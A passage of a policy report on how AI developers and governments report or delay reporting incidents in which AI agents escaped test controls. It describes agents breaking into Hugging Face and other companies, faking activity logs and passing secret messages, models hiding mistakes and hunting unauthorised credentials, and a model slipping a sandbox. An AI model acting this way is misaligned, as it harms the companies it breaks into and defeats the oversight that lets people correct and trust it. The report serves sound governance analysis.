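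OpenAI was faster to announce the breach that prompted its review. In July, it said that agents under evaluation had escaped their controls, reached the open internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, including some private data. The company calls this its most severe incident of the kind.

OpenAI published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. It also notified the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most powerful models. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. In the United States, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

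A prompt report can therefore still leave a government without the facts it wants. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, says that the voluntary investigations that followed this and other incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. When an investigation is voluntary, the company can decide how far it goes.

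### Gemini and the outside tester

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have warned the three companies or a government sooner.

When an outside laboratory tests an AI model, it may see the model misbehave before the developer does, and each may expect the other to report it. A contract between them could specify who must tell the victims and how soon.

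### Anthropic's government forms and police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by its Claude models, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. The company had already briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considered the effects minimal and the behavior much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, in which Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests.

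The report does not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked Anthropic not to. Agencies that receive a report may have their own reasons to keep it secret.

In one of these cases, a model filed visa applications with the State Department in May and August. Anthropic's public report came more than four months after the first applications. The August filings suggest that nobody had noticed the problem in May, or nobody had fixed it. The State Department said its systems were never compromised.

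The dates are clearer for the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic told the police within about two weeks of detecting it.

Anthropic had presented itself as quicker than its rival. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry on October 6 that the company had found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites and would have reported any such breach "within a matter of days or sooner." The police case roughly fits that standard. But a promise to report within days of detection does little for people who are at risk during the months before a breach is detected.

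### The three clocks compared

The table applies the three clocks from the first section to the 2026 cases.

| Case | Event | Detection by the company | Telling others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | Services Australia on September 10; the public on September 24 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | July | The public in July; the EU's AI Office, date unclear |
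| Three companies (Google) | During an outside test | Unclear | The public, nearly two months later |
| State Department forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | The US government by October 9; the public on October 9 |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | The police in early October |

Only two cases have three usable dates and a long delay. In both, the company took longer to detect the event than to tell the people affected. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and the companies supplied the detection dates.

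The table also leaves out undisclosed incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and breached companies, as well as from developers. The public did not learn of them through existing reporting laws.

### Which rules applied?

Several governments have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but no deadline clearly applied to any of these cases when the companies discovered them.

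| Rule | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force, but state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but it is unclear whether it had to |
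| White House demand | Immediately | Came in October, after all five events |

Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI agent's escape has clearly met the three state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, mainly because the definition requires severe harm. The two new laws will therefore shorten the deadline without covering many more events.

If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27 under California's ordinary deadline, or by August 15 under a 72-hour rule, counting from August 12. It emailed Services Australia on September 10. But these laws require reports to authorities in the states that passed them, so OpenAI could have met either deadline without Australia knowing of the breach, unless American officials passed the warning on.

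The White House demand is broader. Hoefer writes that the task force behind it is looking at breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards) and cases in which a model exceeds its limits on its own. But the demand comes from the executive branch, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such escapes. The detailed federal guidance, published the same month as the demand, is voluntary.

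*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that general business law fills little of the gap. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A break-in at a foreign statistics portal could be serious for that country but barely affect the developer's profits. All 50 US states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data, but OpenAI found no sign that its model had seen patients' records. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that deceived consumers by concealing known dangers, but it would first have to learn about them.

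Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it does harm. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is where most of the 2026 cases began. It also recommends specifying which records developers must keep. OpenAI could search for past incidents only because it still had records of old runs. Another GovAI recommendation is to develop better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Victims who cannot tell whose agent broke in do not know which company to ask.

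### OpenAI's own deadlines

On September 16, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, not including the Medicare breach, and published a procedure for disclosing future ones. The earliest of the six had happened the previous October. In these cases, OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or put files on public websites, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

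Under the procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. The third track is for larger investigations, which take longer, and OpenAI expects it to include most complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

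A 12-day limit running from August 12 would have expired on August 28, but the Medicare breach would probably have gone on the slowest track because it involved a foreign government. The shortest deadlines apply mainly to incidents inside the company, which outsiders have the least need to hear about quickly. The deadlines are also for publication, not for notifying affected parties. Kwon later promised to notify affected parties immediately, which would have helped Services Australia more, but this is only a promise.

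Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. A voluntary procedure can still be useful because outsiders can measure the company against it. But OpenAI decides which track an incident belongs on, much as a state under the health regulations decides when it has finished assessing an outbreak.

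### Why were the reports late?

The longest known delays occurred because developers did not notice the incidents. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about two months to find the police tip. Chen told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI had not had enough security controls to catch such incidents and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. This admission is believable because it reflects badly on the company. It is still unclear whether developers could have looked harder, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after a more serious incident led it to search.

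Failure to notice the breach cannot explain the next 29 days of delay. OpenAI said it was still investigating, which probably accounts for some of that time but does not explain why it eventually sent the warning to a public inbox. That looks more like poor preparation than a plan to hide the breach, since OpenAI could have sent no warning at all.

Legal caution may also have contributed to delays. The main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, so Fischer and Presta think companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack into systems on their own. But Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. A candid report could help them make that case. OpenAI's disclosure procedure mentions legal obligations as a possible reason to delay publishing details, though this is weak evidence about any particular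 delay.

Whether OpenAI concealed the incident depends on how much it needed to know before reporting. By August 12 it had identified the portal and recorded the incident, and Services Australia could have acted on that information. By the definition in the first section, withholding it any longer than OpenAI needed for basic checks comes close to concealment, even if the company always meant to report. Google's conduct looks worse on the published dates, because it spoke only when a newspaper was about to publish the story. But without knowing when Google contacted the victims, it would be unfair to say it concealed the incident from them.

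Silence had also become riskier by the time OpenAI decided to report. After July, outside researchers found further incidents that they linked to its agents, and METR and European officials were examining the Hugging Face breach, so *p* in the reporting threshold had risen. OpenAI might have told Australia anyway, but its report is not good evidence of what a developer would do without outside scrutiny.

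### What whistleblowers could add

Employees may know about an incident while their company is still deciding what to do, so they can shorten the time between detection and reporting. They can't do much about the time before detection. In the Medicare case, a whistleblower could have told Australia up to a month sooner, but could not have shortened the seven or so weeks before OpenAI's review found the breach.

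OpenAI's procedure lets employees who think the company should disclose an incident appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them. This helps when a middle manager is blocking a report, but not when senior leaders want to wait. The procedure also gives employees no way to report an incident to a government.

California's SB 53 goes further, barring developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who take concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. But the protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

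An OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn Australia in August would have had trouble meeting those conditions. The breach exposed statistics and internal files, which is far from a catastrophe, and if the law did not require a report, the company broke no reporting rule by waiting. The law also does not list foreign governments among the authorities employees may approach. Such whistleblower protection therefore helps most when a company hides an incident it is already legally required to report.

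## Why might a government hide an AI incident from other states?

Nobody appears to have documented a case of a government knowingly hiding an AI incident from another state. The argument that governments would do so is an inference from how they have acted after other kinds of accidents and from their current motives.

The closest known case involves the United States and China. In spring 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst's report linked it to a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report and found the error. One of the sources who disclosed the incident to CNN that September said, "It almost started a war." Ynet's *AI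 error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account.

The public learned of this dangerous AI event months later, from unnamed sources. It is unclear whether American officials ever told China, so the case does not prove concealment from another state.

Nothing similar has come to light in China. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, according to AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). Most of this happened in controlled experiments, and Reuters found no evidence that such an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported." Chinese companies also face less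 public scrutiny than American ones, and their employees have not issued similar public warnings.

### Prestige and exports

A government that promotes its AI companies abroad may fear that news of a failure will drive customers away. Macmillan had a similar worry in 1957, when he assured Parliament that the Windscale fire had no bearing on the power stations Britain hoped to sell.

Rivals use each other's AI failures as grounds for criticism. China Daily's *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026), a column in a Chinese state newspaper, cites the behavior of OpenAI's agents as evidence of "an industry whose power is growing faster than its accountability." The column does not mention Chinese models, although The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a month earlier Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company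 Moonshot AI, had bypassed a British testing sandbox (an isolated environment for trying out software).

The July breach at Hugging Face gave a Chinese product some good publicity. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, a model from China's Z.AI, to investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

But silence can also damage a reputation. The China Daily column criticizes American companies for notifying others late as well as for the incidents themselves. Outsiders may also find the fault anyway. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) credits the US-based Frontier Security, not Moonshot, with finding that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a sandbox.

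An incident might even be a sign of technical success. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggested in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered the risks Americans were debating. If others share that view, they would also take a Chinese report of a serious control incident as a claim that China had caught up with the United States.

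The US government also has a strong economic interest in its AI companies. A China Daily columnist argues that American growth depends so heavily on AI that officials feel pressure to protect the industry from regulation. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and has a motive to criticize the US, but the argument would apply to any country that depends on a few companies.

### Losing ground in a race

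Reporting an incident may slow down the country that reports it. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models on September 26, after reports of agents behaving unexpectedly. A government that thinks it is in a race may fear that the public will demand such a pause while its rival continues. Khrushchev had a similar reason to hide the R-16 explosion, which happened while he was boasting about Soviet missiles.

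Many people in the United States and China think of AI as a race. Lim and Kok report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in an essay on September 12, 2026, but also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger." Anthropic is one of the companies that would fall behind if China took the lead. Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials have dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and see calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back.

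Suspicion between the United States and China makes warnings less useful. If Chinese officials think that American talk of danger is a tactic, they may ignore a genuine alert, and American officials will have revealed a weakness without any benefit. American officials could also ignore a Chinese alert, because they might see it as a chance to pull further ahead.

Chinese officials do sometimes admit that their country's AI is behind, however. In July, officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told a foreign diplomat that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. The diplomat spoke to Reuters anonymously, and the officials may have wanted to make Chinese AI seem less threatening.

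### Sanctions and export controls

During its 1991 cholera epidemic, Peru lost far more from food bans and reduced tourism than from the disease itself. A government might expect something similar after an AI incident, such as foreign bans on its models or tighter controls on the chips it can buy.

Relations between the United States and China make this fear more reasonable. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation," which means training a model on another model's answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies' report, says the companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness." According to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation*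 (2026), Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, replied that the United States should stop "making unfounded accusations and smearing China" and that the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

These accusations could discourage Chinese companies from explaining their incidents. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. A full account of why Kimi K3 misbehaved would probably have to describe its training data, which would confirm the allegation if it is true. If the allegation is false, an honest account would help clear Moonshot only if American officials believed it.

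The agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers, to make copying them less useful. A Chinese model trained on altered answers might become less reliable. If it then caused an accident, the Chinese company would not want to admit where it got its data, and the American company might not want to admit that it had altered the answers.

A government's export controls on its own companies can have a similar effect. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an AsiaOne article of October 2026, describes draft Chinese rules that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. If the final rules cover technical details of those models, a Chinese company might need a license before it could explain a failure to a foreign government. The draft exempts technology that is already public.

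The US government has restricted its own companies too, placing export controls on two Anthropic models after the CIA director compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, according to OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated news summary. A company that reports an incident involving a surprisingly capable model may therefore lose foreign sales because its own government restricts exports.

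Existing restrictions can also make reporting easier, as in Malani and Laxminarayan's model of disease outbreaks. But this applies to China only if its leaders think that staying silent will not get the restrictions eased and that reporting will not lead to much worse. The September accusations probably made them less confident about what would follow a report.

### Revealing secrets

A government may hide an AI incident because a report can reveal what a model can do, how its operator secures it, or that a project exists at all. In the reporting threshold, K is the damage from revealing this capability information. Governments had the same motive in many of the older cases of concealment, including Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and Nyonoksa.

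The mistake about the Chinese ship shows how K might work. The chatbot had combined public information with classified signals intelligence. If American officials had explained the error to China, they would have revealed that they were collecting intelligence on the ship's cargo, which Chinese officials could have used to protect their communications. They would also have revealed that an analyst had trusted a chatbot to interpret that intelligence, which Chinese officials could have used to embarrass the US military.

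China may have more to hide in this respect, because outsiders know less about its military AI. Two experts told Euronews (*AI on the battlefield*, 2026) that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military. China may still have done so, in which case its first report of a military AI accident would reveal it.

Shen Yi, who directs an institute on cyberspace governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks governments can avoid much of this problem. He told Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, that China and the United States can cooperate without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. He wants them to focus on keeping technical failures from becoming security crises. An American officer could have told China that a boarding operation had begun by mistake and was over, without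 mentioning signals intelligence or a chatbot. But a warning that omits the cause does little to help the other side avoid the same failure.

### Legal responsibility and the strike on Minab

States are generally responsible under international law for what their armed forces do. They are not automatically responsible for a private company's conduct, but a government that knew of a danger and did nothing may be partly responsible. Reporting an incident would establish a date by which the government knew. The Soviet Union had a more direct legal reason to lie about Sverdlovsk, because the truth would have confirmed that it had broken a treaty.

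Governments face the greatest legal exposure when their armed forces use AI. During the war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

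The companies involved have not accepted that AI caused the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an Outlook India article of September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision. Both companies have contracts and reputations to protect. Their statements are also compatible with the officials' account, since software working as designed could have produced a wrong target from old intelligence, and a person could then have approved it.

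The Pentagon's silence is poor evidence that AI was to blame. Officials might withhold the findings to protect intelligence sources, to avoid giving Iran evidence for a legal claim, or because they have not finished their investigation. They would have the same reasons if AI had not been involved, and they have not hidden the strike itself. But if they know that AI contributed, their silence would fit the definition of concealment, because other armed forces that use similar tools need to know what went wrong.

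The US military also has a stake in the reputation of these tools. One expert Euronews interviewed in March expected the military to keep using Claude or another chatbot in its operations.

Fear of liability is a weaker reason to withhold an urgent warning than to withhold the results of an investigation. A government can warn another state that an AI agent is attacking that state's hospitals without saying who was at fault. If the government delays the warning, the agent does more damage and the victims have a stronger legal claim.

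### Sabotage

A government might also fear that a rival would attack the failed project. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction." Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible methods, from cyberattacks on data centers to nuclear strikes.

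Loss of control could provoke such an attack. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that a state in control of a superintelligence could threaten its rivals, while a state that lost control of one could endanger every country. Rivals therefore have a reason to intervene in both cases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that a state might sabotage a rival because the rival's AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

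These works are about deterrence, but they also imply a reason to hide incidents. A government that admitted losing control of its most advanced system would confirm to its rivals that the project was both far along and dangerous. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s for a similar reason.

Delaney splits the sabotage argument into three steps and gives a rough probability for each, assuming the United States is the leader. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American development, delaying it by at least six months. He also gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three steps would happen.

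A government deciding whether to report would care mainly about the first two steps, because sabotage does damage whether or not the victim backs down. Multiplying the probabilities of those two steps gives 42 percent. But these are one researcher's guesses about a race to superintelligence, and reporting an ordinary control incident is surely much less likely to provoke an attack.

Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that large state-backed projects might learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, which would leave only the threat of missiles. Delaney notes that nobody has defined how much progress would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage if they saw a project as an imminent threat to their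 survival.

A rival could use a report of an incident to find vulnerable systems. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger his country's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An official who believes this would hesitate to tell Washington which Chinese systems an AI agent had broken into, at least until engineers had repaired them.

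Yet the fear of sabotage can also be a reason to report. A government that learns from its spies that a rival has lost control of an AI system may assume the worst. If the rival quickly sends word that the operator has contained the system, this could remove the reason for an attack, provided the government receiving the message can check it or has learned to trust such messages.

### Reasons to warn a rival

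A government's most self-interested reason to send a warning is to avoid being mistaken for an attacker. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American power grid on its own, American officials might well blame the Chinese government. In the distillation case, American agencies have already alleged that the Chinese government probably knew what Chinese companies were doing. A warning sent before the Americans traced the agent would be much more believable than a denial afterward. The same is true for an American agent in a Chinese network.

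Such a warning would have to come quickly. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Lim and Kok, and software can reach a company abroad as easily as one nearby. Governments usually have days or weeks to prepare for a disease outbreak, but an agent could do its damage within hours, so a government that waits to finish its investigation may warn other states too late.

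Both governments also say they share the danger. Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, said on September 1 that models escaping from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks," but did not say whether she meant American or Chinese models. The regulator's safety frameworks have included loss-of-control scenarios since 2024. Xi said during his visit to Washington that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good." On the American side, Bessent announced the proposal for a notification system.

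These statements show that officials take the risk seriously, or at least want to seem to, but the statements don't commit anyone to reporting an embarrassing failure. Chinese calls for cooperation after the ship incident concerned an American mistake, and Bessent announced the American proposal two days after CNN published the story. Neither government is publicly known to have warned the other about a failure of its own.

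A government may also send warnings in the hope of receiving them. That requires some confidence that the other side will respond, and the record is discouraging. Thorbecke recalls that in 2023 Chinese officials declined a crisis-line call from the Pentagon about a suspected spy balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the US and Chinese governments make a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine exchanges about minor failures would let each government learn, while little is at stake, whether the other reciprocates.

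A rival may already know about the incident. Delaney expects China to watch American AI development closely and doubts that American companies can keep its spies out. If the rival does know, a report reveals less, and a government that stays silent mainly loses the chance to explain what happened. But spies may learn that something went wrong without learning why, so a government could still hope to hide the most damaging part.

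How these motives balance depends partly on which events count as reportable. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated memo, suggests that each government report an incident within 48 hours if it seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000 or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship would have met none of these conditions, because officials caught it before anyone boarded.

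## How do unclear definitions and not looking delay reports?

Governments and companies can delay a report without lying. They may be unsure whether an event meets the legal definition, or they may never have looked closely enough to learn of it.

### A word that decides whether a duty exists

The 1986 nuclear convention requires a warning if a release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, but it does not define significance. An official with uncertain readings can therefore wait for better ones in good faith. Careful wording in public statements also delays warnings. Wuhan officials said there was "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission, and TEPCO described the Fukushima meltdowns as "core damage". These phrases were easy to defend but left out what people at risk needed to know.

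California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event, three of which require harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists those three as tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. (Gomez and colleagues include property damage in the first, but the law firm's summary does not.) A California Assembly bill analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the fourth category, which does not require harm.

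That category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the breach against these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The breach arguably met the second condition because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The risk condition was the hardest to meet, because the breach did limited damage and was far from a catastrophe.

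On August 10 Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. Later that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the deception much easier to prove, but officials could still argue that the breach did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

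The law requires proof too early, because officials need details to judge whether a breach shows increased risk, and they would normally get those details from a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says SB 53 is supposed to generate evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policies. It cannot do this well if companies need to report only events whose danger is already clear. Even OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

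### The dispute over the European definition

The European Union's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" mainly by its results. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

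Lawyers disagree about whether this covers the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta think it arguably does not, because the breach caused none of these harms. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report this breach but that companies might not have to report future ones. One possible argument for coverage is that the agents reached private data, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. It is also unclear whether the act applies to models that escape while a company is still testing them, a question raised by the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

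This uncertainty has already affected what officials receive. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office but filed no formal report on a later discovery, the "RubyGems" incident. The office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. A formal report would still have mattered, because the act requires companies to report possible corrective measures as well as the incident itself.

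The US federal definition of a control incident would cover more of these events because it does not require harm and includes breaches of implicit limits. The Hugging Face breach fits easily. The Medicare breach and the visa applications probably do too, although a company could argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant." But the guidance containing this definition is voluntary. The White House has separately called disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalties for companies that don't comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

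### Bug, misuse, attack or uninstructed action?

Even a clear definition is hard to apply in the first hours after an event, when nobody knows what kind of event it is. For example, if an AI agent run by a company in one country breaks into a hospital network in another, the break-in has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What would confirm it | Control incident under the federal definition? |
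|---|---|---|
| A faulty setting connected a test to the live network | The test's configuration | Only if the agent also exceeded its limits |
| A customer told the agent to break in | The customer's instructions | No |
| An outsider hid commands in a document the agent read | The document | No |
| The agent broke in on its own while doing another task | A full record of its instructions and actions | Yes |

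The hospital may see the same network traffic in all four cases, while the company or its customer has the evidence to tell them apart. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public learned only on July 21 that the agent was OpenAI's. Reuters did not link OpenAI to the May hijacking of a German website until September.

The operator may not have a reliable answer either. OpenAI's agents had faked some of their own logs. In other cases, no AI company would have any logs to check. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm could run entirely on its victims' machines.

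Responsibility is also often divided, since one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third use it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a discussion among 36 experts, points out that confidentiality clauses often stop these companies from seeing one another's data, so each can plausibly claim the problem began elsewhere.

All this gives governments plausible deniability. If the hospital's government complains, the other government can truthfully reply that it does not know what happened. A government that had ordered the attack could say the same, or blame an agent that acted on its own, so the victim has little reason to believe an honest explanation. Detailed logs could support that explanation, but they might also reveal what the model can do (the damage K in the reporting threshold). An honest government may therefore wait to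 report until it has proof it is willing to share.

### Reporting before anyone is certain

Governments can reduce this delay by agreeing in advance on what should trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria. Officials would first check whether AI helped cause the event, then whether existing law excludes it, and then whether it is on a short list of events that always need escalation. The remaining criteria, also applied in order, cover links to earlier incidents, the kind and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses that reveal a problem others may share. Officials would then escalate the event to other countries, send a milder alert, or take no international action.

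The researchers tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the alerts was for an autonomous agent that had acted against its developer's aims. A case of military AI targeting led to no action because the framework keeps existing legal exclusions for military use. This is a serious gap for warnings between rival states, whose most dangerous accidents may be military.

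Some reporting criteria outside AI law are much easier to apply than those in it. EU rules for banks and other financial firms use measurable thresholds for computer failures, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, an outage of over 24 hours, or losses above €100,000. An engineer can check these the same day, whereas it takes a lawyer to decide whether an event infringed laws protecting fundamental rights. But a model that escapes, copies itself and then does nothing would cross none of these thresholds.

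Criteria written for single events can also miss a pattern, so Gomez and colleagues would assess incidents with a common cause together. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* similarly criticizes draft EU guidance for assuming that an incident involves one agent, happens once and has a simple chain of cause and effect. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. Developers may also have nothing to report because others detect the harm. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* says that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected certain state-run influence campaigns.

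Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident. This two-step process would have suited the Medicare breach. They would also base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a safety failure. A company can usually answer those questions before it knows how much harm the event did.

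The main objection to low reporting thresholds is that they would flood officials with reports, but a quick severity score could help officials choose which ones to study. Suppose companies notice 1,000 odd events a year, ten of them serious. A high threshold produces 20 reports, including four of the serious events, and officials study them all. A low threshold produces 500 reports, including nine of the serious events, but officials can study only 100. If they choose at random, they will find about two serious events. If a severity score puts eight of the nine among the first 100, they will find eight, twice as many as under the high threshold.

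The objection is therefore strongest where officials have no good way to sort reports, and Ziosi lists how to sort them among the choices California still has to make. The Future Society's summary suggests making reports mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses, while GovAI wants both to be mandatory. Voluntary reporting is easier for officials, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report near misses.

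### A duty that rewards not knowing

Clear definitions don't help if nobody looks for the events they describe. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that forcing companies to disclose what they know about a product's dangers can lead them to learn less.

Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a safe product and 40 for a dangerous one. Both kinds are equally common, so buyers will pay 70 for an untested product. A test costs the company 5. If the company must publish the result, it will get 100 half the time and 40 the other half. That averages 70, or 65 after paying for the test, so the company does better by not testing.

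Suppose instead that disclosure is voluntary and that only half of all companies are able to test. Those with bad results stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from companies that never tested. Buyers will then pay 60 for a product with no published result. A company that tests gets either 100 or 60, which averages 80, or 75 after the cost of the test. That is more than the 60 it would get without testing, so every company that can test does. Buyers learn which products passed, whereas under the mandatory rule they learn nothing.

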